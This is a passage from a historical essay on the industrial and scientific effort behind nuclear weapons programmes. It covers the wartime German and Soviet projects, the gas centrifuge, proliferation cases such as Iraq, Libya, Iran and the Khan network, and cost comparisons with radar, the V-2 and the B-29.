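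Materials and air raids were more serious obstacles. German industry made about 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, a seventh of what the pilot reactor at Clinton held. Allied bombers would almost certainly have hit a plant the size of K-25. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach. They think Germany might just have been able to make a few plutonium bombs, probably in underground plants, if it had begun a determined programme by mid-1940.

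### Was it the physics?

Another explanation is that the German scientists made mistakes. In the best-known version, in January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and got too high a figure. The German project then gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Heisenberg blamed Bothe after the war. Ord also treats the measurement as an error and calls it a surprisingly important stumbling block.

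Bothe's error was small, according to *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024). He used a wrong value for one property of carbon, as Fermi did, and correcting it lowers his result by only about a fifth. German graphite did absorb too many neutrons, because it contained more boron than any graphite Fermi considered using. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), also thought Bothe had measured correctly and that the impurities were too slight for chemists to detect.

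The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They were able to continue because a small company in Pennsylvania was already using an unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite. The government then took over the capacity of the largest graphite manufacturer within a week. Germany imported American petroleum coke until January 1940. After that, its manufacturers increasingly had to use coke made from coal, which the steel industry also needed. Park and colleagues conclude that giving up on graphite was reasonable for a country short of the right materials. Bothe's measurement is therefore better evidence for the importance of industry than of scientific errors.

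Nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function or how much uranium-235 it would need, which Frisch and Peierls had done in Britain in a few days. Popp and colleagues consider the lack of a German equivalent to the Frisch-Peierls memorandum the greatest obstacle, because it left officials with no basis for a decision. In their view, a German bomb programme was "never started".

Walker disagrees, arguing that the scientists did as much as they could with their resources. He considers the two countries' results comparable until the summer of 1942, when the United States began investing heavily in industrial plants and the war made research in Germany harder. Wellerstein also thinks the lack of an industrial programme matters much more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions. Heisenberg's defenders connect the two explanations. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium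 Project 1939* (2016) argues that he understood that a bomb was possible in principle, and that the government dropped it because the industrial effort was too great for wartime.

The better explanation depends on the date. The United States took 31 months from approving its plants to testing a bomb. If Speer had received all the American science in June 1942 and Germany had matched that pace, it would have tested a bomb in January 1945, four months before it surrendered. Germany would almost certainly have been slower, because its factories were being bombed. By 1942, better physics would have come too late. In 1940, a convincing estimate might have mattered a great deal, because Germany still had time to build.

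### Britain and Japan

Britain led the world in bomb theory in 1941, thanks to the MAUD Committee. The committee's report had little effect in Washington at first, because Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

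Churchill decided that summer to go ahead with a bomb. But German air raids and a shortage of money made large enrichment plants impractical in Britain, as Nagamiya explains, and the country came to depend on American industry. Many of its scientists joined the Manhattan Project. Britain tested its own bomb only in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, although it had known more than the Soviets in 1941. The comparison is a little unfair, because the British government did not decide to build its own bomb until 1947, but it still took five years from then, even with scientists who had worked at Los Alamos.

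Japan had about 100 researchers working on the bomb, but it was short of uranium and never came close to producing fissile material.

### What the Soviet Union got for nothing

The Soviet Union is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when the science is already available. It had good physicists of its own. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons, but the German invasion in June interrupted their work before they could publish.

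That autumn a Soviet agent in London, John Cairncross, passed on a summary of the MAUD report. It reached Moscow at about the time American scientists were reading the original, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. In 1943 it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Holloway estimates that even in early 1945 no more than about 1,000 people were working on it.

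The Soviet Union kept receiving stolen information about the Manhattan Project. For a couple of years most of it came from Britain, which was exchanging information with the Americans, according to the Nuclear Museum. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team, moved to Los Alamos in 1944 and later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the stolen documents totaled 10,000 typed pages.

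Some of the most useful intelligence the Soviet Union received was simple. Soviet physicists had concluded in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium, and they had not thought of using plutonium in a bomb. In 1943 they learned from spies that natural uranium would work in a reactor and that the reactor would make plutonium. They learned from later reports about the problem that had made the plutonium gun unworkable, which they could not have discovered themselves because they had no plutonium to measure.

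The first edition of the Smyth Report, an official American publication, had a sentence about reactor poisoning, the effect that had stopped the first reactor at Hanford. Censors removed the sentence from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the subject was important.

Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, though Ord cautions that nobody can know for sure. The project did not benefit fully from the spying, because Kurchatov had to hide where his information came from. Many of his colleagues thought he had remarkable intuition, or that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, knew more than most. He later told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to finish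 quickly.

### What it still had to build

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. The following January he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. The table compares the main Soviet dates with those of the Manhattan Project, taking Groves's appointment as the start of the American crash programme.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
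|---|---|---|
| Crash programme begins | September 1942 | August 1945 |
| Order to build the first large reactor | December 1942 | March 1946 |
| First self-sustaining chain reaction | December 1942 | December 1946 |
| First large reactor starts | September 1944 | June 1948 |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| **From crash programme to test** | **34 months** | **48 months** |

The Soviet Union had a description of a working bomb before it ordered its first large reactor, but it still took 14 months longer than the United States. The reactor alone took 27 months from order to start-up, compared with 21 at Hanford. The stolen science did not reduce the number of builders either. About 45,000 worked on the Chelyabinsk-40 plutonium plant in the Urals in 1948. Hanford's construction camp housed the same number of people in July 1944, when DuPont was building three reactors, each designed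 for two and a half times the power of the Soviet one.

Enrichment took even longer. Despite help from German specialists, the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, six years after the Smyth Report outlined the American methods. Kurchatov had chosen to start with plutonium because he was short of uranium. But the Soviet Union, like the United States, built plants for both routes, so knowing that plutonium worked did not save it the cost of the enrichment plants.

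### Uranium

Kurchatov needed 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for the first large one. Medvedev writes in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that Kurchatov began with 700 grams of powder. Ord writes that the Soviets had a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943, but that would still have been about 1% of what Kurchatov needed.

The Soviet Union's known uranium deposits were in the mountains of Central Asia, where donkeys carried the ore down to the processing plant, up to 100 kilograms at a time. At the end of 1944, the whole Soviet uranium industry employed 500 people. Even in 1947, the Central Asian mines supplied only enough ore for about 25 tonnes of uranium metal, a sixth of what the large reactor needed.

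Most of the early Soviet uranium therefore came from abroad. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the experimental reactor, which matches the lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in East Germany, and Czechoslovakia also had a mine.

The search for uranium is one reason the Soviet project became so large. Official figures for 1951, which Holloway cites, show more than 600,000 people involved. About 200,000 were mining in Eastern Europe, and more than 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the plants and the weapons laboratory.

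The Manhattan Project's contractors employed about a fifth as many people at their peak as the Soviet program did. The real gap was smaller, because the Soviet figure dates from two years after the first test and the American one presumably leaves out the miners in the Congo. Even without miners and prospectors, the Soviet total is about 300,000.

### Forced labour

The Soviet atomic project employed hundreds of thousands of people in the late 1940s, and many of the builders were prisoners, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. Medvedev reports that Chelyabinsk-40 had 20,376 prisoners at the end of 1947 and that the weapons laboratory at Sarov, east of Moscow, had more than 10,000. The main enrichment site had 10,000 in 1949. Almost 50,000 German prisoners of war were working in the East German and Czechoslovak uranium mines in 1948.

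At Hanford, a fifth of the construction workers left every month. Soviet prisoners often could not leave even after serving their sentences, because they knew where the secret sites were. The authorities shipped many of them to Magadan, on the Pacific coast, to work in other mines.

The uranium shortage also made the work more dangerous. In January 1949 the large reactor had to shut down because the tubes that held its uranium were corroding. The safe solution was to discharge the uranium into a pool of water, but this would have damaged some of it, and there was too little fresh uranium for a new load. Beria, Kurchatov and the other leaders decided to save the intensely radioactive uranium by having people remove and sort it by hand.

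The work took 39 days. The plant's chief engineer later wrote that thousands of prisoners took part, and Medvedev found no record of how many fell ill or died. Kurchatov sorted uranium himself and received a damaging dose of radiation. He had promised a bomb by 1947, but the test did not take place until August 1949.

### How long would the monopoly last?

Groves expected the United States to be the only country with the bomb for as long as twenty years. But in September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned the Secretary of War that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, about as Bush and Conant had predicted.

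Groves's forecast depended heavily on his belief that good uranium ore was rare. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. American forces had also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany that the Soviets were about to occupy. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* lists uranium supply among the main things that Western intelligence wanted to know about the Soviet project.

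Groves was right that uranium would be the Soviet Union's worst shortage, but he was wrong to think it would last. Hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war. Once governments wanted it badly enough, geologists found it in many different kinds of rock, and a state that did not care about the cost could use low-grade ore.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s, American officials worried less about the Soviet Union than about the next country to want a bomb, which they called the "Nth country". The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested whether such a country could design one without access to secrets. In 1964 it gave the task to physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Three took part in all, using published sources and some computing and technical support from the laboratory.

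The experiment ended in 1967, after about three person-years of work over two and a half years. Livermore's experts apparently judged the design credible.

Ord's estimate of the Manhattan Project's labour implies that it took about 70,000 times as much work as the young physicists' experiment. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, the young physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published nuclear physics. They also did not have to manufacture or test anything or, most importantly, obtain fissile material. The experiment showed that by the 1960s keeping bomb designs secret offered little protection, but it could not show how long a small country would need to build a bomb.

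The Soviet programme obtained the science much faster than it could produce the material for a bomb. The MAUD Committee's findings reached Moscow within about three months, and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb arrived within about three months of the July 1945 test. Producing the plutonium for a Soviet bomb took four years, and producing the enriched uranium took six.

Four years was still a short time for a country that had just lost 26 or 27 million people. The Soviet Union built the bomb that quickly because it had heavy industry, access to foreign uranium and a government willing to put the project ahead of almost everything else. A country without these would have gained far less from the same 10,000 pages.

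## Have later inventions made the plants unnecessary?

In the early 1950s, a small group of captured specialists in the Soviet Union built a reliable gas centrifuge, something the Manhattan Project had tried and failed to do. The centrifuge enriches uranium with far less electricity and floor space than the wartime plants needed. It is the clearest case in the bomb's history of better ideas replacing heavy industry.

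### The method the Manhattan Project dropped

Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston suggested spinning a gas to separate its isotopes in 1919, before the discovery of fission. The method works because the heavier atoms press harder against the wall. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes more than a decade of failed experiments in the United States, Germany and Britain. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia finally separated the isotopes of chlorine in 1934. The United States then led the field, according to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009).

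The centrifuge was one of the favoured methods of enriching uranium early in the war. In 1941 it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion (Wellerstein 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). But Beams could not get his machines to run reliably, and the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge from their production plans in November 1942. Wellerstein dates the end of the effort to 1944, presumably because some research continued until then. After the war gaseous diffusion worked well enough that few Americans saw a reason to return to the centrifuge.

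The Soviet Union had meanwhile searched Germany, Austria and Czechoslovakia for experts and carried off whole laboratories, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts. One of its prisoners, the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, worked out with Max Steenbeck and their colleagues how to keep a centrifuge running smoothly.

The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956. American intelligence officers soon found him, and in 1958 and 1959 he repeated the work at Beams's university, where nobody seems to have classified it. The US government tried to make centrifuge research secret in 1960, but by then the main advances had come from abroad, and European scientists were free to continue.

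Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands later formed Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations. By 2008 only two gaseous diffusion plants were still running, one in the United States and one in France. Kemp said in his 2025 lecture that centrifuges now provide all the world's enrichment capacity outside Argentina.

### Could the wartime teams have found it?

Kemp thinks the wartime centrifuges could have been made to work. In a 2012 history, which Wellerstein summarises, Kemp argues that three fairly simple mechanical changes "solved essentially all the mechanical problems" of the machines. The changes needed no special materials, and most of the engineering dated from around 1900. He thinks Beams had a flawed preliminary design that nobody developed as far as it could go.

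Four years earlier, in an article with Wood and Glaser, Kemp gave a less damning explanation, that nobody had yet perfected reliable bearings for such speeds. Both accounts can be true, since the parts may have existed in 1942 without anyone knowing which ones to combine, or how. William Broad of the New York Times, whose article appears in History News Network's *Who Invented the Centrifuge?* (2004), describes the advances in centrifuge design as slow and gradual.

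The project's organisation of research probably made failure more likely. Wellerstein points out that it tried many methods but usually gave each one to a single laboratory under a single leader. If Beams chose the wrong approach, no rival group was trying a better one. Groves did put several teams on the barrier for K-25, but by then he had a half-built factory that was useless without it, whereas nobody had started building a centrifuge plant.

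Even a good centrifuge might have come too late. Kemp found that later programmes took about two years on average to develop one, and most of those teams already knew it could be done. A team that started again in November 1942 and matched that average would have had a working machine at the end of 1944, but would still have had to build a plant. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb was complete by July 1945.

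If the planners had known how to build the later centrifuge in 1942, though, the project could have cost much less. If centrifuges had done the work of K-25, Y-12 and S-50 for a twentieth of the cost, and the planners had trusted the uranium gun bomb enough to do without plutonium, the project would have cost about $490 million, or 26% of the actual total. Excluding the Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities, which mostly served the big plants, lowers the figure to about $335 million, of which Los Alamos and the research line make up 43%. Science's small share of the real budget therefore reflects the enrichment methods of the time as much as the general requirements of building a bomb.

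The factor of twenty is optimistic for the 1940s because it comes from comparing K-25 with a plant that a country could build with the tools of 2014.

### K-25 and the $20 million plant

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) compares K-25, which had 12,000 workers and 44 acres under one roof, with the kind of centrifuge plant that was possible by the 1960s. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build one that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the passage.

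The two plants differ greatly in output. Kemp said in his lecture that K-25 could make enough uranium for about 20 bombs a year, so the table divides its cost and staff by 20 to make the comparison fair. The table converts K-25's construction cost to 2014 dollars using the Brookings conversion to 1996 dollars and the rise in consumer prices from 1996 to 2014. It assumes the small plant has a staff of about 40.

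| | K-25 | Small centrifuge plant | Ratio | Ratio per bomb of yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs' worth of uranium a year | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Construction cost (2014 dollars) | $7.9 billion | $20 million | 395 | 20 |
| Staff | 12,000 | about 40 | 300 | 15 |

The adjusted cost ratio is too low for the war years, because K-25 relied on Y-12 for the final enrichment. Adding the construction costs of Y-12 and S-50 raises the ratio from 20 to about 33. The estimate of 20 bombs a year looks reasonable for the whole complex, since Oak Ridge's output in December 1945 would have supplied about ten bombs a year even with the wasteful Hiroshima design.

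The floor space needed shrank even more than the cost. Kemp told his students that centrifuges with the capacity of K-25 would take up about 25,000 square feet, the size of a large gymnasium. K-25 covered almost 77 times that area.

Centrifuges use far less power than the older diffusion plants. Wood and colleagues give about 160 watts per square metre for a typical centrifuge plant and 10,000 for a diffusion plant. Kemp's figure for K-25, the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, is doubtful, however. He writes that by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, but Detroit had a little over 1% of the country's people, and all of Oak Ridge never took more than about 0.9% of the country's electricity. Detroit probably used more than Oak Ridge, since a centre of war production is unlikely to have used much less electricity per person than the national average.

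The $20 million also covers only enrichment. A country still needs uranium ore, as well as people who can turn the uranium into a gas and later make the enriched product into a weapon. Centrifuges don't help a country produce plutonium. According to Kemp, a country that builds even a small reactor for that purpose should expect to need five to ten years to get it running.

### Twenty countries and their centrifuges

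Kemp's stronger evidence is a survey of countries that have tried to build centrifuges. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said he studied the history of 21 programmes, examined what the machines require, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used once-secret studies by the American and British governments.

Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Both counts put the proportion at about two thirds.

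Australia had the slowest programme on record. It never employed more than six people, none of whom had worked on enrichment or fast rotating machinery before. They had a working machine after about six years, which amounts to at most 36 person-years. Adding the roughly three person-years that the Nth Country Experiment took to design a bomb brings the total to under 40, compared with 220,000 for the Manhattan Project.

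Those 40 person-years produced a design on paper and a machine in a laboratory. Kemp measures development time only until a country is ready to build a plant, and he requires only that the technology be good enough to make a bomb, which is a lower standard than a commercial operator would want. Even a rich industrial country can fail to get from one machine to a lasting plant. Japan built a large enrichment capacity, and by Kemp's account almost all of it eventually broke.

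Kemp concludes that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary factories became advanced enough to make centrifuges. This fits his view that the United States could have built one during the war, since it had the most advanced industry in the world. Most other countries had to wait for better machine tools. Centrifuges therefore still required industry, but by the 1980s many countries had already developed enough of it for other reasons.

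Libya is the clearest failure in the survey, and Iraq may be another. Kemp blames their political and bureaucratic institutions, and says that a state still has to know how to run a research programme.

### Why did later bomb programmes do worse?

Later bomb programmes have been slower and less successful than early ones, according to the political scientist Jacques Hymans, which suggests that the technology has not become so easy. His *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* counts seventeen projects in which a government firmly committed itself to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when he wrote in 2013, and those three took about seventeen years.

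Hymans blames management. In the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, scientists and engineers largely controlled their own work, and leaders let them settle technical questions on technical grounds. Most of the later projects were in countries where rulers could interfere as they liked, and they interfered more when they wanted a bomb more.

China is Hymans's example of a poor country that managed its bomb project well. It tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of its own target, while it was isolated and in turmoil. General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, put expertise above political loyalty and told people, "As a manager, I am a servant." Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would have missed the chance, because the Cultural Revolution soon sent many of the country's scientists to work on farms.

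Iraq had money but managed its program badly, spending roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade without making any highly enriched uranium. According to 1993 CIA testimony quoted on exportcontrols.info, Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, though only a few hundred were key people. Iraq spent about fifty times Kemp's minimum, without adjusting for inflation, and employed well over a hundred times as many people as his small plant would need.

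That contrast is a little unfair to Kemp, because Iraq was paying for a whole weapons project. Iraq began its secret centrifuge work in the summer of 1987 and, with help from several German engineers, had tested a machine by the time the Gulf War interrupted the work in January 1991. Three and a half years is slower than Kemp's average but far from hopeless.

Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant on the black market. When inspectors came to remove it, much of the equipment was still in its packing crates.

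Hymans also notes that the unsuccessful countries had a higher average income than the successful ones when they started, so a shortage of money can't explain the difference. But income is a weak measure of industrial ability. Oil can make a country rich without giving it machine shops or experienced engineers, and Iraq and Libya were both oil states. A lack of industry may have caused some of the failures that Hymans attributes to bad management.

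Hymans and Kemp both think that organisation is now the hard part, and both cite Libya. But Kemp expects institutions to hold back only a few states, while Hymans thinks most developing countries would struggle. Kemp's figure of two years covers developing a centrifuge, while Hymans's seventeen years runs from the political decision to a bomb. A government could therefore develop a centrifuge quickly and still get stuck at a later stage.

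*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* counts no net gain in nuclear powers between the end of the Cold War and 2014, since one country acquired the bomb and one gave it up. But the small number of nuclear powers does not settle whether a bomb still requires the plants, because most countries have never tried to build one. Kemp mentions Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built weapons, and thinks that many governments are content to know they could. Hymans's comparison is better evidence because it leaves out countries that did not want a bomb.

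### The blueprints that slowed their buyers

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for Urenco in the Netherlands, copied its centrifuge designs in the 1970s and took them to Pakistan. His network later sold parts and plans to other countries. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues that these transfers hindered the bomb's spread, although they look like a clear example of knowledge spreading it.

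Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and that Urenco had already abandoned the design. They also came without the designers' tacit knowledge, which people gain from doing a job and can't easily write down. Pakistan dropped its own simpler design for Khan's, then took six years to finish the machine. Countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average.

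Iran and Libya inherited the same problems. Because all the customers used similar parts, intelligence agencies could follow the trade. American and British officials knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they traced a shipment of parts from the factory to the ship that carried it. What they learned about the machines also helped sabotage Iran's plants, including with the computer virus Stuxnet. North Korea did better with Khan's technology, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not bring that test forward.

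Montgomery goes too far in concluding that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation overall. The network slowed countries that might have done better alone, but Pakistan did get its bomb, and North Korea's centrifuges have probably added to its stockpile. The six-year figure, which Montgomery takes from Kemp, also supports Kemp's case, because countries that worked the problem out for themselves were three times as fast as Pakistan, which had stolen drawings. Pakistan lacked understanding of the technology, and an engineer who has that may need very little else.

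Montgomery predicts from cases like this that 3D printing, AI and satellite imaging will have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. Each can help both a government that wants a bomb and the governments trying to stop it. AI might speed up the design of centrifuge parts, for instance, but it might also help analysts spot the workshops that make them. Much of Montgomery's evidence about AI comes from studies published in 2020 and 2021, and the systems have changed a great deal since then. The argument about organisations and countermeasures does not depend on those studies, but it does depend on the assumption that new tools will keep arriving without the tacit knowledge needed to use them.

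### Small plants are harder to find

The wartime plants were impossible to hide from anyone who could fly over them. A diffusion plant's power supply could also reveal it. Wellerstein recounts how the CIA studied a photograph in a Soviet magazine of a switchboard near Sverdlovsk. Over several months, its analysts matched the board to known users of electricity, found that a great deal of power was unaccounted for, and so discovered a diffusion plant.

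Centrifuges offer far fewer such clues. By Kemp's account, the United States did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union was using them until 34 years after the first Soviet centrifuge plant, partly because many officials could not believe that the Soviets had moved on from diffusion. China's programme went unnoticed for about 21 years and Libya's for 16. When agencies did discover secret programmes, it was usually by watching the people involved.

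Montgomery is less pessimistic. He notes that heat from its buildings probably helped reveal a secret North Korean site, although Wood and colleagues had thought centrifuge plants gave off too little heat for infrared cameras to detect. Open-source analysts with satellite pictures have also become much better at finding hidden facilities.

### Iran

Iran shows how slow a centrifuge programme can be and how much its plants still matter. Kemp dates the programme's start to 1985, and Iran tested its first complete group of linked centrifuges 21 years later, in April 2006, although it had agreed to suspend the work for part of that time. By late May 2025 it was running about 18,000 centrifuges at three sites, two at Natanz and one deep underground at Fordow, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes.

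Iran has always said that its plants are for reactor fuel, and the existence of a plant doesn't disprove that. Wood and colleagues point out that a plant big enough to supply one commercial reactor could also enrich uranium for dozens of bombs a year. A small plant can be more suspicious than a large one, because it may be able to supply a few weapons but not a reactor. Kemp observes that several countries have enough capacity for a few weapons but far too little to fuel their reactors. Governments also consider secrecy, and whether a country that cites energy security has learned to make the fuel itself.

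The programme has cost far more than its centrifuges. Kemp puts the cost of sanctions since 1995 at about $360 billion in 2025 dollars, mostly in lost exports, foreign investment and oil deals. That is roughly eight times the cost of the Manhattan Project at the same prices.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all its known enrichment plants except one, at Isfahan, whose condition nobody outside Iran can confirm. Iran had declared that plant to the IAEA on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats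 believe the plant is in a network of tunnels.

More attacks on nuclear facilities followed in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors still have not returned to the bombed sites. The IAEA has also been unable to monitor Iran's centrifuge production since early 2021, so Iran may have stored machines elsewhere.

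Two governments thus considered enrichment plants worth going to war over, eighty years after K-25. Bombing can set a country back by years if it has to replace thousands of machines. But a plant like K-25 would have stayed at a known location, whereas Iran could in principle rebuild in a building that looks like any other. Uranium that a plant has already enriched also stays enriched after the plant is bombed. *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News, 19 November 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding access for the IAEA, which still could not verify what had become of Iran's enriched uranium.

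## Do other strategic weapons need as much industry?

Most new weapons of the Second World War cost far more to manufacture than to invent. The Manhattan Project spent 9% of its budget on science, which was not especially low by that standard. The bomb was unusual because almost all of its industrial cost came before the first weapon, whereas a navy could use radar as soon as a workshop had built one set.

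### Four other wartime weapons

The table compares research and production spending for the American B-29 bomber, the German V-2 rocket, American radar, and the proximity fuze, a tiny radio that made a shell explode when it came near an aircraft. Amounts are in millions of wartime dollars, with marks converted at 2.5 to the dollar.

| Weapon | Research | Production | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
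| B-29 | at most 1,300 (estimate) | 2,400 (estimate) | at most 34% (estimate) |
| V-2 | 560–680, including test sites and factories (estimate) | 120–240 (estimate) | at most 70–85% (estimate) |
| Radar and radar jamming | at least 157 | 3,300 | at least 4.5% |
| Proximity fuze | at least 26 | 1,000 | at least 2.6% |

The research figures for radar and the fuze come from *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) and cover only contracts let by Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development. The armed forces and private companies paid for more research. According to *Radar*, an official 1945 account by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology grew to almost 4,000 people, and the Army and Navy had about 3,600 more in their own radar laboratories. If those laboratories cost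 as much per person as the Radiation Laboratory did, research made up about 7% of spending on radar.

The Radiation Laboratory cost about $100 million, and its designs led to $1.5 billion of production, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Research was therefore about 6% of the combined total.

The B-29 figures are rougher. Nuclear Companion's *How much did the Boeing B-29 Superfortress cost?* gives an early estimate of $3.7 billion for 3,943 aircraft, at $620,000 each. At that price, the aircraft account for $2.4 billion. The other $1.3 billion probably paid for factories, tools and spare parts as well as research, so research must have made up well below a third of the total.

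The V-2 production figure is based on about 6,000 rockets at 50,000 to 100,000 marks each. The rest of the programme's 2 billion marks paid for development, test sites and factories. Research may therefore have cost more than production, which was not true of any of the three American weapons.

The V-2 was also the worst value for money. The historian Michael Neufeld, interviewed in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), calls it "an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a one-ton bomb". It killed about 5,000 people, fewer than the at least 10,000 prisoners who died in the programme that made it. With development included, each of the roughly 3,200 that Germany launched cost about $250,000. A B-29 cost two and a half times as much, but it carried several tons of bombs and could fly many missions.

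Neufeld thinks the rocket came too early. It became a worldwide threat only when it had nuclear warheads, bigger engines and much better guidance.

B-29s could have strategic effect without the atomic bomb, but only in large numbers. In March 1945 almost 300 of them burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people in one night. In August a single B-29 did comparable damage to Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. Atomic bombs removed the need for hundreds of aircraft, but the United States first had to build the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford to make them.

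Radar cost the United States more than the atomic bomb did. TIME's *Science* (1945) put the spending at nearly $3 billion, about one and a half times the cost of the bomb. Radar had its greatest strategic effect in Britain in 1940, before most of that money was spent, when a chain of stations detected German raids early enough for fighters to wait on the ground until they were needed. The first five stations had been working since March 1938.

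The proximity fuze made anti-aircraft guns much deadlier. In the summer of 1944, guns on the English coast went from destroying 17% of the German flying bombs that crossed their zone to 74%, though they also had new radar and aiming computers. Carnegie Science ranks the fuze as the war's biggest research and development project after the atomic bomb and radar. But research on rockets cost three times as much by Gross and Sampat's figures, so the ranking can hold only if it includes production.

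### Factories that could start small

American radar research cost nearly as much as all the Manhattan Project's science, $157 million compared with $171 million. Both programmes then spent much more on industry, but at very different stages.

The fuze shows the difference. Work began in August 1940, and a complete fuze first worked in a test firing in September 1941. Factories began assembling about 500 fuzes a day a year later, and on 5 January 1943 a shell fitted with one brought down a Japanese aircraft, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze*. The first shipment to the Pacific was only 5,000 shells. At the 1942 price of $732 each, their fuzes cost less than $4 million, although the government had by then ordered about $60 million worth.

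The big factories came later. American companies had made more than 22 million fuzes by 14 August 1945, over half of them that year, and the price had fallen to $18 each. HistoryNet puts the total cost at more than $1 billion. Some designs that worked were hard to mass-produce. Five companies developed miniature radio tubes that could survive being fired from a gun, but one could make them only in a laboratory, another never exceeded 4,000 a day, and a third reached only 20,000. The main supplier made 260,000 a day.

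The number of ships and cities the fuze could protect depended on industrial output, but production did not delay its first use for long. A tenth as many fuzes would still have protected some ships, whereas a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's uranium would have been useless because it was too little to sustain a chain reaction.

### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb shows how much a single idea can achieve once the plants exist. It gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. Fusion on this scale needs such extreme conditions that weapon designers have always used a fission bomb to start it.

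Edward Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since 1942, and President Truman ordered work on it to proceed in January 1950. That year, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others suggested that Teller's design would fail. The design also seemed to need a great deal of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors could make only by making less plutonium. Early in 1951, Ulam and Teller devised a different design, which soon convinced many of the doubters. The United States tested it about twenty months later, on 1 November 1952. The explosion was equal to roughly 10 million tons of TNT, nearly 700 times that at Hiroshima.

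The Manhattan Project took 31 months from the approval of its plants to its first test. The hydrogen bomb took less time partly because nobody had to wait for fissile material. Oak Ridge and Hanford had been running for years. By the time Eisenhower became president, the country was making 644 bombs a year, according to Schwartz, editor of *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study of the cost of American nuclear weapons. The government was also building new plants in Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina.

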